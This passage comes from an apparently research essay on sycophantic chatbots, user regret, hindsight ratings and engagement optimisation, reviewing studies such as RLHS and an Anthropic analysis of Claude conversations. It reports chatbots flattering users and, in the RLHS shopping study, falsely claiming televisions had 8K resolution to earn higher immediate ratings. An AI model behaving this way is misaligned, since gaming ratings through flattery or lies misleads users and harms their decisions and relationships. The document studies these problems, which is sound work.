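The result may not carry over to chatbots because TikTok is worth more when friends use it. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, reports that users valued TikTok 33% more when their peers were on it. The woman's chatbot works just as well if none of her friends have one, and she misses no news from them by staying away for an evening.

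Still, a weaker trap is possible. If her friend is also getting nightly reassurance from a flattering model, the woman may not want to be the only one hearing criticism. Both might prefer that neither had the flattering model, but each might keep using it while the other does. In the trial by Cheng and colleagues, flattered participants were less willing to repair their relationships, so flattery harms other people in the way a trap requires. No one seems to have tested for such a trap, but Bursztyn and colleagues' method could do so by asking users what they would pay to switch to a candid model alone, and what they would pay if the other person had to switch too.

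### What these tests would show for chatbots

Some chatbot users feel that they have lost control of their use. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit posts by Character.AI users, several of whom shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One wrote about skipping classes to use the app. But people who post about addiction are not typical users, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that critics doubt whether chatbot addiction is a real condition. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) warns that heavy use can remain purposeful and under control. For example, someone who spends six hours a day writing software with a chatbot may have planned to do so.

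Price data can't settle the question either. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. Users would need $124.50 on average, but half would do it for about $11. The offers were hypothetical, and the researchers leave out any cost of what they call "digital addiction". A person with a strong craving would also demand a high price to stop, so the estimate would count her craving as a benefit.

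The chatbot trial most like Allcott's is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI assistants. They asked half to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

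The longer break made people slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and they saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general well-being did not detectably change. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so they suggest that chatbots replace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe.

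Participants who had stopped for longer said they were still using AI less two weeks afterwards. Some of them shared their ChatGPT records, which showed an average fall of 68 minutes over the fortnight, but the difference between the groups was far from statistically significant. So there is no clear sign yet of the lasting effect that Allcott and colleagues found for social media, though only 326 people shared their records, too few to rule out a modest effect.

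The trial shows that a break from chatbots can do people some good, but not that their earlier use was a self-control problem. They may not have known that they were losing contact with other people, which would be a mistake about the consequences. Their willingness to stop for $40 a week isn't much evidence either way, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures suggest that many ordinary users would stop for less.

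Other studies are relevant to self-control but don't test it directly. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers gave up language models for four days and kept diaries, but nobody offered them limits on their use. Knowledge at Wharton reports an experiment in which more than 200 students trained at chess for three months. Some could ask for computer help whenever they liked, and they used it sparingly at first. "Self-regulation is hard, even when you know something isn't good for you," said Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers.

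No published trial appears to have offered chatbot users optional limits or let them block a flattering model in advance. Such a trial could give people an app with both models, clearly labelled, and show how often each one takes the user's side. Every Sunday, participants would predict how often they would pick each model in the coming week. A randomly chosen half could also lock the flattering model for particular hours or topics, starting the next day. Locking it by topic would be better than limiting minutes, because the woman may want to stop asking about her friend without losing help with her tax return.

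The models predict different results.

| If users are … | They pick at midnight | Would they lock the flattering model? | Their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a consistent plan | Flattering | No | Accurate |
| Present-biased and naive | Flattering | No, they see no need | Too little flattery |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Flattering | Yes | Accurate |
| Tempted but able to resist | Candid | Yes | Accurate |

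The lock alone would not distinguish users who follow a plan from naive ones, so the trial also needs their predictions. Researchers could announce in advance a small payment for using the candid model, as Allcott and colleagues did with their bonus, to see whether people who expect to form a habit act on that expectation. They would also have to check whether users get around the lock by opening another firm's chatbot. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, about 19% of those who finished the longer break had used AI when they weren't supposed to, even with $80 at stake.

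### Does the earlier plan deserve priority?

Suppose the trial finds that many users lock the flattering model on Sunday and try to unlock it at midnight. Calling this a self-control problem already gives their Sunday preference priority over their midnight one. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that it is difficult to judge people's welfare when their preferences change over time, since what helps a person at one moment may harm them at another. They think it natural in most situations to take the long-run view, which is how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future.

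The case for that view is that tomorrow's regret will hurt just as much when it comes, and the woman discounts it at midnight only because it is a day away. On Sunday she weights every day of the coming week equally. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the conflict by assuming that her preferences never change. She has one ranking of menus, and removing a temptation makes her better off by that ranking. But they infer the ranking from what she chooses before the temptation arrives, so anyone who doubts her judgement then will also doubt the conclusion.

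One reason to doubt this is Bernheim and Rangel's objection that a choice about later choices is just one more choice. The planner may also have biases of her own. On a calm Sunday afternoon, the woman may not remember how bad a quarrel feels at midnight, and she may like to think of herself as someone who doesn't need comforting. If the comfort is really worth 10 points but she guesses 6 on Sunday, flattery does her 1 point of good overall, because its harm is still 9 points. The lock takes that benefit away. Ek and Samahita's results suggest that such mistakes happen.

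The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, however. Return to the case where flattery gives 6 points now, costs 9 the next day, and β is 0.6. Suppose that at midnight the woman compares two nights of flattery, tonight and tomorrow, with two nights of candour. Flattery gives her 6 points tonight. Tomorrow she pays 9 and gains 6, and the day after she pays 9 again. At midnight this is worth

6 + 0.6 × (−9 + 6 − 9) = −1.2

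So even at midnight, despite her present bias, she would rather have candour on both nights than flattery on both. She would most like flattery tonight and a lock that starts tomorrow. Her preferences on Sunday and at midnight differ only about tonight.

Even at midnight, a firm could therefore offer her a lock that starts the next day, as the limits in Allcott's experiment did. She would have reason to accept it whether or not she gave extra weight to the present, and the firm would not have to decide which of her choices was wiser. If her estimate of 6 points was wrong, she should find out after a few weeks with the lock. The firm could then ask her, once on a calm afternoon and once late at night, whether she wants to keep it. If she says yes both times, the objection that the planner is merely a second self with its own bias is much weaker. If she says yes only in the afternoon, the lock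 may be depriving her of something she needs.

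## Do users later regret what they rated highly?

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice. Suppose the flattering model helps the woman write a second message to her friend, demanding an apology. She gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it. Two weeks later her friend still hasn't replied, and she wishes she had never asked the chatbot. This second judgment is a hindsight rating, which a user gives after seeing how the advice turned out. If users often regretted advice they had rated highly, a firm could doubt the first ratings based on users' own later judgments, without relying on its own view of what is good for them.

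### Regret in real conversations

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations and identify those that could lead people to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues were spying on them, declare somebody's partner "toxic", or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sent word for word.

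Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the risky conversations about right and wrong, users nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and rarely argued with the answer.

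To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across topics, so a tendency to rate personal chats higher than coding help can't fully explain it.

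The researchers then picked out the rated conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Where users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs-up fell well below average. In similar cases from the December conversations, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. But where users had come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. In the December conversations, some such users had ended relationships or lost money, yet most still held the belief.

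People regret advice only if they notice that it went wrong. The woman can see that her friend hasn't answered, but if she now believes that her friend is selfish, she may go on trusting the model. A firm that checked only for regret would find the badly worded message but miss the false belief. That is a serious gap when the problem is flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement was the most common way conversations put users' beliefs at risk, and that those beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel.

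Experience alone may not correct the mistake either. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people never learned whether the assistant had been right. Their confidence shifted towards its position by 43 to 46 percentage points on average, whether the assistant was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture, and they relied on it as much in later rounds as in earlier ones. In a version that told people the outcome, reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged.

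The split in the Claude ratings partly reflects how the researchers identified their cases. Expressions of regret were among the signs that a user had acted against their own values, so the count mostly left out people who were pleased with what Claude had written for them. It therefore doesn't show that people who act on a chatbot's advice usually regret it. The signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users are more likely to make. Those ratings still suggest that some users praise conversations that have misled them, provided the classifier was right about which beliefs were false. Its judgments are probably fairly reliable for an elaborate conspiracy theory, but much less so for a quarrel described by only one side.

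We also don't know how much regret the data leave out. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't count users who regretted sending a message but never went back to tell Claude. Anthropic warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical and probably rate conversations that went unusually well or badly. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

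High ratings for risky conversations would matter less if they didn't affect training. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite risky answers. The chosen replies were about as risky as the average reply. So the reward model didn't favor risky replies the way users seemed to, but it did little to steer the chatbot away from them.

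### Training a chatbot on hindsight

If users' first ratings come too early, a firm could wait and ask again. But collecting the thousands of ratings needed for training this way would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice just to see what happens would sometimes be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", proposes simulating the outcome instead.

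Their argument starts from what a user does when rating advice on the spot. She has to guess how well things will go, and the advice itself affects her guess. In simplified form,

immediate rating ≈ E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ E[U], given a simulation of the world that the conversation can't influence

Here U is how much the user benefits, and E[U] is its expected value. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic, but making her too optimistic doesn't raise the hindsight rating.

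Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score an unsuitable purchase at −1 and buying nothing at 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable option. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the televisions has 8K, the shopper buys it expecting a score near 1 but gets −1. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. She would therefore rate the lie above the truth immediately, but below it in hindsight.

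In training, a large language model played the customer. It questioned the chatbot, chose one of three products or none, and then received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. After two such conversations, it picked the one with better service, and the researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. They trained other chatbots the same way, except that the simulated customer made the comparison before learning the outcome.

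With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the average benefit fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots of both kinds on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

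| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Hindsight rating | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A firm that compared only first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. People who benefited more from the hindsight-trained chatbot tended to give it higher first ratings, but there was no detectable link for the other chatbot. How well first ratings reflect benefit may therefore depend on how honest the model is. If so, a measure that worked for a firm's last model may not work for a more flattering one.

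Hindsight was unusually easy in the shopping task because the requirement was clear, the answer arrived within minutes, and whether a television had 8K was a matter of fact. But the study missed one kind of mistake. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly steered away from a good product had no reason to regret the decision. The woman would be in the same position if the flattering model persuaded her not to ring her friend, because she wouldn't find out how the call would have gone.

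A quarrel would also be much harder to simulate. The shop simulation could check a table of product features, but a simulation of the quarrel would have to predict how the friend would react, mostly from the woman's account of her. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the chatbot can't change those errors through what it tells the user. That seems right, but the errors could still train it to give bad advice. If simulated friends forgave every harsh message, the chatbot would learn to recommend harsh messages. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated situations that unfold in several stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

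Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to other subjects. On a standard test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the original model scored 68.5%. Training on immediate feedback about shopping raised the score to 70.0%, and training on hindsight feedback lowered it to 66.7%. These changes are in the direction Liang and colleagues would predict, but they are far smaller than the differences in the shopping study.

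### Later verdicts on personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had.

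Following the advice had no measurable benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A similar share of each group, about 6–8%, had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by then, so there was no sign of lasting harm.

Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, though not whether they regretted it. On a five-point scale, those who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, whose advice was about hobbies. People may give credit to any advice they have taken, or those who already feel better may be more willing to follow advice and to say that they feel better. A good hindsight rating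 is therefore weak evidence of benefit unless a firm has something to compare it with.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and it didn't compare a flattering model with a candid one. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice if it had flattered them during the conversation. That is only a correlation, but it suggests flattery could affect what people do as well as how they rate the conversation.

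*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found better results for a chatbot built for one purpose. People who had a single session with it, in which it challenged their beliefs about a break-up, were less distressed a week later than people who only filled in questionnaires. Some users valued its directness, but others found it uncomfortable. The comparison group had no chatbot, so talking about the break-up may have helped people as much as having their beliefs challenged. Still, an uncomfortable session could deserve a better rating a week later than it got on the day.

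*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured regret directly in a trial where 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. Users of the three versions did not differ detectably in regret at the end. But the regret questions were about sharing personal information, not about the advice, and participants answered them right after the last session, before they had much time to see any consequences. The trial gives no reason to think that users regret personalised chatbots more, but it can't settle whether they regret flattering ones.

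Regret about a relationship with a chatbot can be more mixed. In Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the 16 young adults who discussed their AI companions thought the relationship had been good for them overall. They described feeling calmer, more confident or better at talking about their emotions. But some also felt guilty or ashamed, and one man said part of him wished it had never happened. Seven had broken up with their companions, and five of the seven later went back, some because they were lonely.

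### How far to trust regret

Regret is useful evidence because it draws on information the user didn't have when she gave her first rating, and it reflects her own aims instead of the firm's. But people tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was largely due to chance, which psychologists call outcome bias. Suppose the woman follows the candid model's advice and apologises, but her friend has just lost her job and sends a cruel reply. The woman may regret apologising, although the advice was sensible. If she had followed the flattering model's poor advice and waited for an apology, she might have had nothing to regret, because the friend might have happened to ring her for a lift to the airport.

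A firm can account for luck by comparing large groups. If it randomly gives each model to 1,000 people with similar quarrels, bad luck should affect both groups about equally. Suppose 300 quarrels get worse with the candid model and 500 with the flattering one. If everyone whose quarrel got worse regretted taking the advice, the firm would see fewer regrets with the candid model and correctly favour it.

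Random assignment doesn't help if the model also affects who notices the harm. Suppose the flattering model persuades 60% of the 500 people whose quarrels got worse that their friends were entirely to blame. Only 200 of them now regret taking the advice, compared with all 300 in the candid group. The flattering model looks better by this measure, even though it made more quarrels worse. To find the error, the firm would need other evidence of how the quarrels went, such as whether the friends were speaking again.

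Other people's opinions can create regret too. The man who wished his AI romance had never happened said everyone has exams, but not everyone turns to an AI partner to cope with them. Another participant began to doubt what she was doing after reading comments that mocked people like her. A third lied about his companion because his friends, many of them artists, strongly opposed AI. Their discomfort may be better evidence of stigma than of harm from the companions.

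Disapproval can also be useful, since an outsider may notice something the user has missed. If the woman regrets her message because her sister calls it cruel, the sister may be right. A single question about regret wouldn't show whether the woman still regrets the message after thinking about her sister's reasons or is only embarrassed that somebody found out.

The hardest cases involve people who have changed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her chatbot companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim of that", but didn't think it was a big problem. Another said she could probably accept a loveless marriage, because her companion had already given her an ideal relationship. Neither seems to regret the change, though each might have objected if told about it beforehand. The boyfriend might object now, but a survey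 of users wouldn't include him.

Smaller changes may happen quickly. After five days of conversations, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial were more accepting of people who share intimate details with AI or seek its friendship. Two of the three groups were also less comfortable asking friends for advice than at the start. People who come to see confiding in a chatbot as normal are less likely to regret it, whether their view changed because they learned something or merely because they got used to it.

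If a year of using the flattering model made the woman unwilling to put up with disagreement, she might not regret losing the friend, even though the thought of it would have dismayed her on the night of the quarrel.

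## Can a firm infer reflective interest from its data?

A chatbot firm has far more data on what users do than on what they later think of their behaviour, so it would help to infer their later views from their behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have tried this, mostly for social media and video sites, and their work suggests that usage data aren't enough. The firm also has to assume that some part of users' behaviour is deliberate, and the usual assumptions are riskier for chatbots than for videos.

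### How a longer session can leave a user worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while system 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Once the app is open, the user goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to system 1. System 2 can stop only when an item fails to appeal. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the firm to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and has to guess whether the guest wants more.

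Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but we can treat each reply from a chatbot as an item. Four numbers then describe a session:

- v is the average value of a reply to system 2, for as long as the user still has something to gain.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time a reply takes.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that she still has something to gain from another.
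- p is the chance that a reply pulls her into the next one on impulse, which they call moreishness.

On average she reads 1/(1 − q) replies before she has got what she came for. She then reads another p/(1 − p) on impulse, which take up her time and give her nothing. So

replies read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app.

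Suppose that for the woman who quarrelled with her friend, W is 1 throughout. The firm tries three new versions of its chatbot.

| Version | v | q | p | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Has more to offer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Is more moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Spreads its advice thinly | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Each new version lengthens her sessions from two replies to five, so the firm can't tell the versions apart by session length. But one of them more than doubles her benefit, while the others remove most of it. With the moreish version, she gets what she came for in two replies and then reads three more that she would rather have skipped. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the version with the longest sessions can fail to be the best one for the user only if it is either more moreish than the best version or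 holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Sympathetic replies may be both more comforting and harder to put down. If each increase of 0.1 in p also added 0.2 to v, the woman's benefit would rise from 4 points to 5 as p went from 0 to 0.5, then fall. But a firm that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.88, where she would gain nothing.

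### Why users may quit without warning

Suppose that only moreishness changes. As p rises from 0 to 0.8, the woman's sessions lengthen from 2 replies to 6 and her benefit falls from 4 points to 0. Beyond 0.8 she expects opening the app to leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The firm's figures improve steadily until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and point out that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users.

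Users would quit at different points. A user with better things to do, whose W is 2, would leave once p passed 0.5. The number of users could therefore start to fall while sessions were still getting longer among those who stayed, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that firms watch for this combination. This check is useful but late, because each user leaves only after losing all the benefit the chatbot once gave her.

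If the woman misjudges the chatbot, the warning may never come. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth. Suppose the flattering chatbot's replies are really worth 0.5 each, because they make the quarrel worse, but she believes they are worth 3. She would keep opening the app after careful thought, and be worse off each time. Kleinberg and colleagues trace the problem to impulse, but flattery can also mislead deliberate judgment.

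### What it costs users to teach an algorithm

A user who knows that a firm learns from her behaviour could try to get what she wants by changing how she behaves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how hard this would be. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm uses what it has learned about the user to offer whatever it predicts will produce the most engagement. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking but may delay their progress.

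Suppose that the woman's conversations last 10 messages in flattering mode and 4 in candid mode. An algorithm that maximises messages will choose candour for her only if she turns flattery down more than 60% of the time. If enough other users would also refuse it that often, the algorithm starts with candour and nobody has to refuse flattery. If most users like flattery, it starts with flattery, and she has to refuse it to show that she is different.

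Refusing has a cost, because she gets something out of flattery too. Say that a flattering conversation is worth 3 points to her and a candid one 4. By refusing tonight she gives up 3 points in order to gain 1 point in each later conversation. Shirali shows that this pays only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(candid) / (r(candid) − r(flattering)) = 4/(4 − 3) = 4

Here r is the value of a conversation, and γ is the weight she gives to the next conversation relative to this one. The left-hand side is roughly the number of conversations she looks ahead, so she must look more than four ahead. If flattery were worth 3.8 points, she would have to look more than 20 ahead. A less far-sighted user accepts flattery every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

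A button labeled "less like this" would let the user show what she wanted without refusing every flattering conversation, even if pressing it was a small nuisance. If she lost 0.2 points by pressing it, she would need to look three conversations ahead instead of four.

This theoretical result assumes that users know what each kind of conversation is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. Chatbot users also have an easier signal than any in the model, since they can ask for blunt answers. But Shirali's algorithm responds to signals only because they help it predict engagement. The burden of signalling is also heaviest for short-sighted users, whose behaviour is most likely to mislead the firm. A firm that wanted to know these users' considered preferences would do better to seek other evidence than to wait for them to change their habits.

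### Is a return visit deliberate?

One possible source is the decision to come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, argue that a session which merely gratified an impulse may bring a user back soon but has no lasting effect, while a useful session goes on bringing her back for longer. They model the rate at which a user returns as

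rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)]

Here μ is her background rate of visiting and t is the time since each session. The first term in the brackets is the impulsive pull of that session, and the second is the effect of its usefulness. The a's set the size of each effect, and the β's set how fast it fades. In the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength and the effect of usefulness to about 37%.

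Agarwal and colleagues prove that a firm with enough data could estimate the two effects separately if the effects fade at different speeds and the content varies enough. The firm could then recommend whatever has the larger lasting effect. The researchers tested this only on synthetic data generated from the same model, so the test shows that the method works if people behave as they do in the model, but not whether real people behave that way.

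The method separates a pull to return that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one usefulness is an assumption, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to warm chatbots even as they found them less engaging. If attachment brings people back, its effect would appear to fade slowly, so the method would count it as usefulness. A firm that used the method to compare companion chatbots could therefore choose the one that people found hardest to give up.

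Kleinberg and colleagues also treat opening the app as a system 2 decision, though they note exceptions, such as a video that a friend has embedded in a message. Notifications and the habit of reaching for a phone are also exceptions. A firm could ask a random sample of users, as they open the app, whether they had planned to and what they came for. The answers would help distinguish the woman who wants a letter checked from the woman who has just seen her friend's name on her screen, but not a considered plan from an attachment that she has built her evening around.

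### Asking users what they value

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine users' choices with their ratings. They give each item two qualities. Enrichment is what the user genuinely wants from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. Both qualities affect choices and ratings, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings, because people think harder when they rate something than when they pick it.

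Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.4 in the woman's choices and 0.8 in her ratings, with temptation making up the rest.

| Model | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Candid | 5 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

She picks the flattering model but would rate the candid one higher. If the firm knew the weights, it could calculate the enrichment from the two scores. Anwar and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and it did better than methods that ignored temptation. But people usually rate a film after finishing it, whereas a thumbs-up for a flattering reply comes seconds after the praise. The assumption is more plausible for delayed ratings, whether from real users or simulated hindsight.

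Even a firm that measured enrichment perfectly would need to know what users would do otherwise. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and sent it back unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with few alternatives. Similarly, candid advice does the woman no good if she leaves for another company's flattering chatbot. If she would otherwise ring her friend, the most enriching option may be not to talk to a chatbot at all. The firm can't tell from its own logs which she would have done.

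The best evidence comparing behaviour with stated preferences comes from social media. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected, largely by predicting engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

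Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the algorithm's were also angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. So engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. A chatbot firm might likewise find that return visits are a good guide to what users want when they ask for help with coding, but not when they ask for advice about quarrels. It would miss this difference if it looked only at the average.

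Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been little civil disagreement to include. Still, the result suggests that asking people what they want may not get rid of flattery. If the firm asks the woman whether she wants more replies like this one, she may deliberately ask for more agreement.

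### Why surveys are hard to use

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms used surveys about individual items, such as whether a post was "worth your time". Firms show these surveys to only a small fraction of users, so they train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform said that its predictions typically correlated with real answers at about 0.2, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

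Wording affects the answers too. Participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", which allowed finer distinctions between favourable answers. Cunningham and colleagues note that a firm can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support a change it already wanted to make. A chatbot firm that wanted to keep its flattering model could probably find a question that favoured it.

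Even if a firm surveys a random sample of users, those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of users think their time with a chatbot was well spent, and 10% of them answer the survey, compared with 5% of the rest. About 67% of respondents would then say their time was well spent. This bias would matter less when comparing two versions of the chatbot, unless one version also changed who answered. A survey inside the app also misses everyone who has quit, including people who quit because of the chatbot's advice.

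The firm may learn more from questions about use if it asks people how long they had wanted to stay and compares their answers with its logs. In the moreish version of the earlier example, the woman wanted 2 replies and read 5, and the gap of 3 is a measure of moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against just minimising this gap, since it would be zero if she never used the chatbot. They also suggest checking whether satisfaction rises with the length of a session. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

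A delayed survey gives people time to see results, but the firm has to decide how long to wait. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether the most recent answer should count, or an average over the last day, week or year. One of their fictional executives proposes using the answers of similar people with more life experience. The firm could ask users who had the same kind of quarrel a year ago which advice they now value. That would avoid the wait, provided those users care about the same things as the woman.

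### Choices in advance, optional limits and long trials

A firm can let users make choices away from the moment of temptation instead of asking for their opinions. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Milkman and colleagues, who found that the films customers of an online DVD rental service added to their queue differed from the ones they watched first. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a setting that the woman chooses on a calm afternoon. Using that setting as the standard assumes that she predicts her own needs better in the afternoon than at midnight, which isn't always true.

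Optional limits, like other commitment devices, can also give a firm evidence of users' reflective interests. If more users start adding break reminders as a firm optimises for engagement, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the extra engagement is making users worse off. A reminder also creates a pause in which system 2 can take over, so if many users leave straight after one, the content was probably moreish. This assumes that leaving at a pause is a considered decision, but the pause may just be a convenient moment to stop.

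But few people change such settings. On most platforms in the workshop, at most a few percent of users had adjusted what they saw, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Neither figure cleanly measures what people want. Most people in the phone trial by Allcott and colleagues did keep limits, but the researchers had guided them through the setup. So if few chatbot users blocked a flattering model, that would be weak evidence that the rest wanted it.

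In *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld propose learning when each user should take a break, because people now have to set up reminders themselves. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a model in which interest declines during extended use, so constant consumption can eventually drive people away. But the aim in both papers is long-term engagement, and the break that most reliably brings a user back next month may not be the best one for that user.

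Firms can also run longer trials. Facebook once removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered within three months and then rose above that of the comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues say that launch tests typically last one or two weeks, which would have been too short to show the long-term effect in either case.

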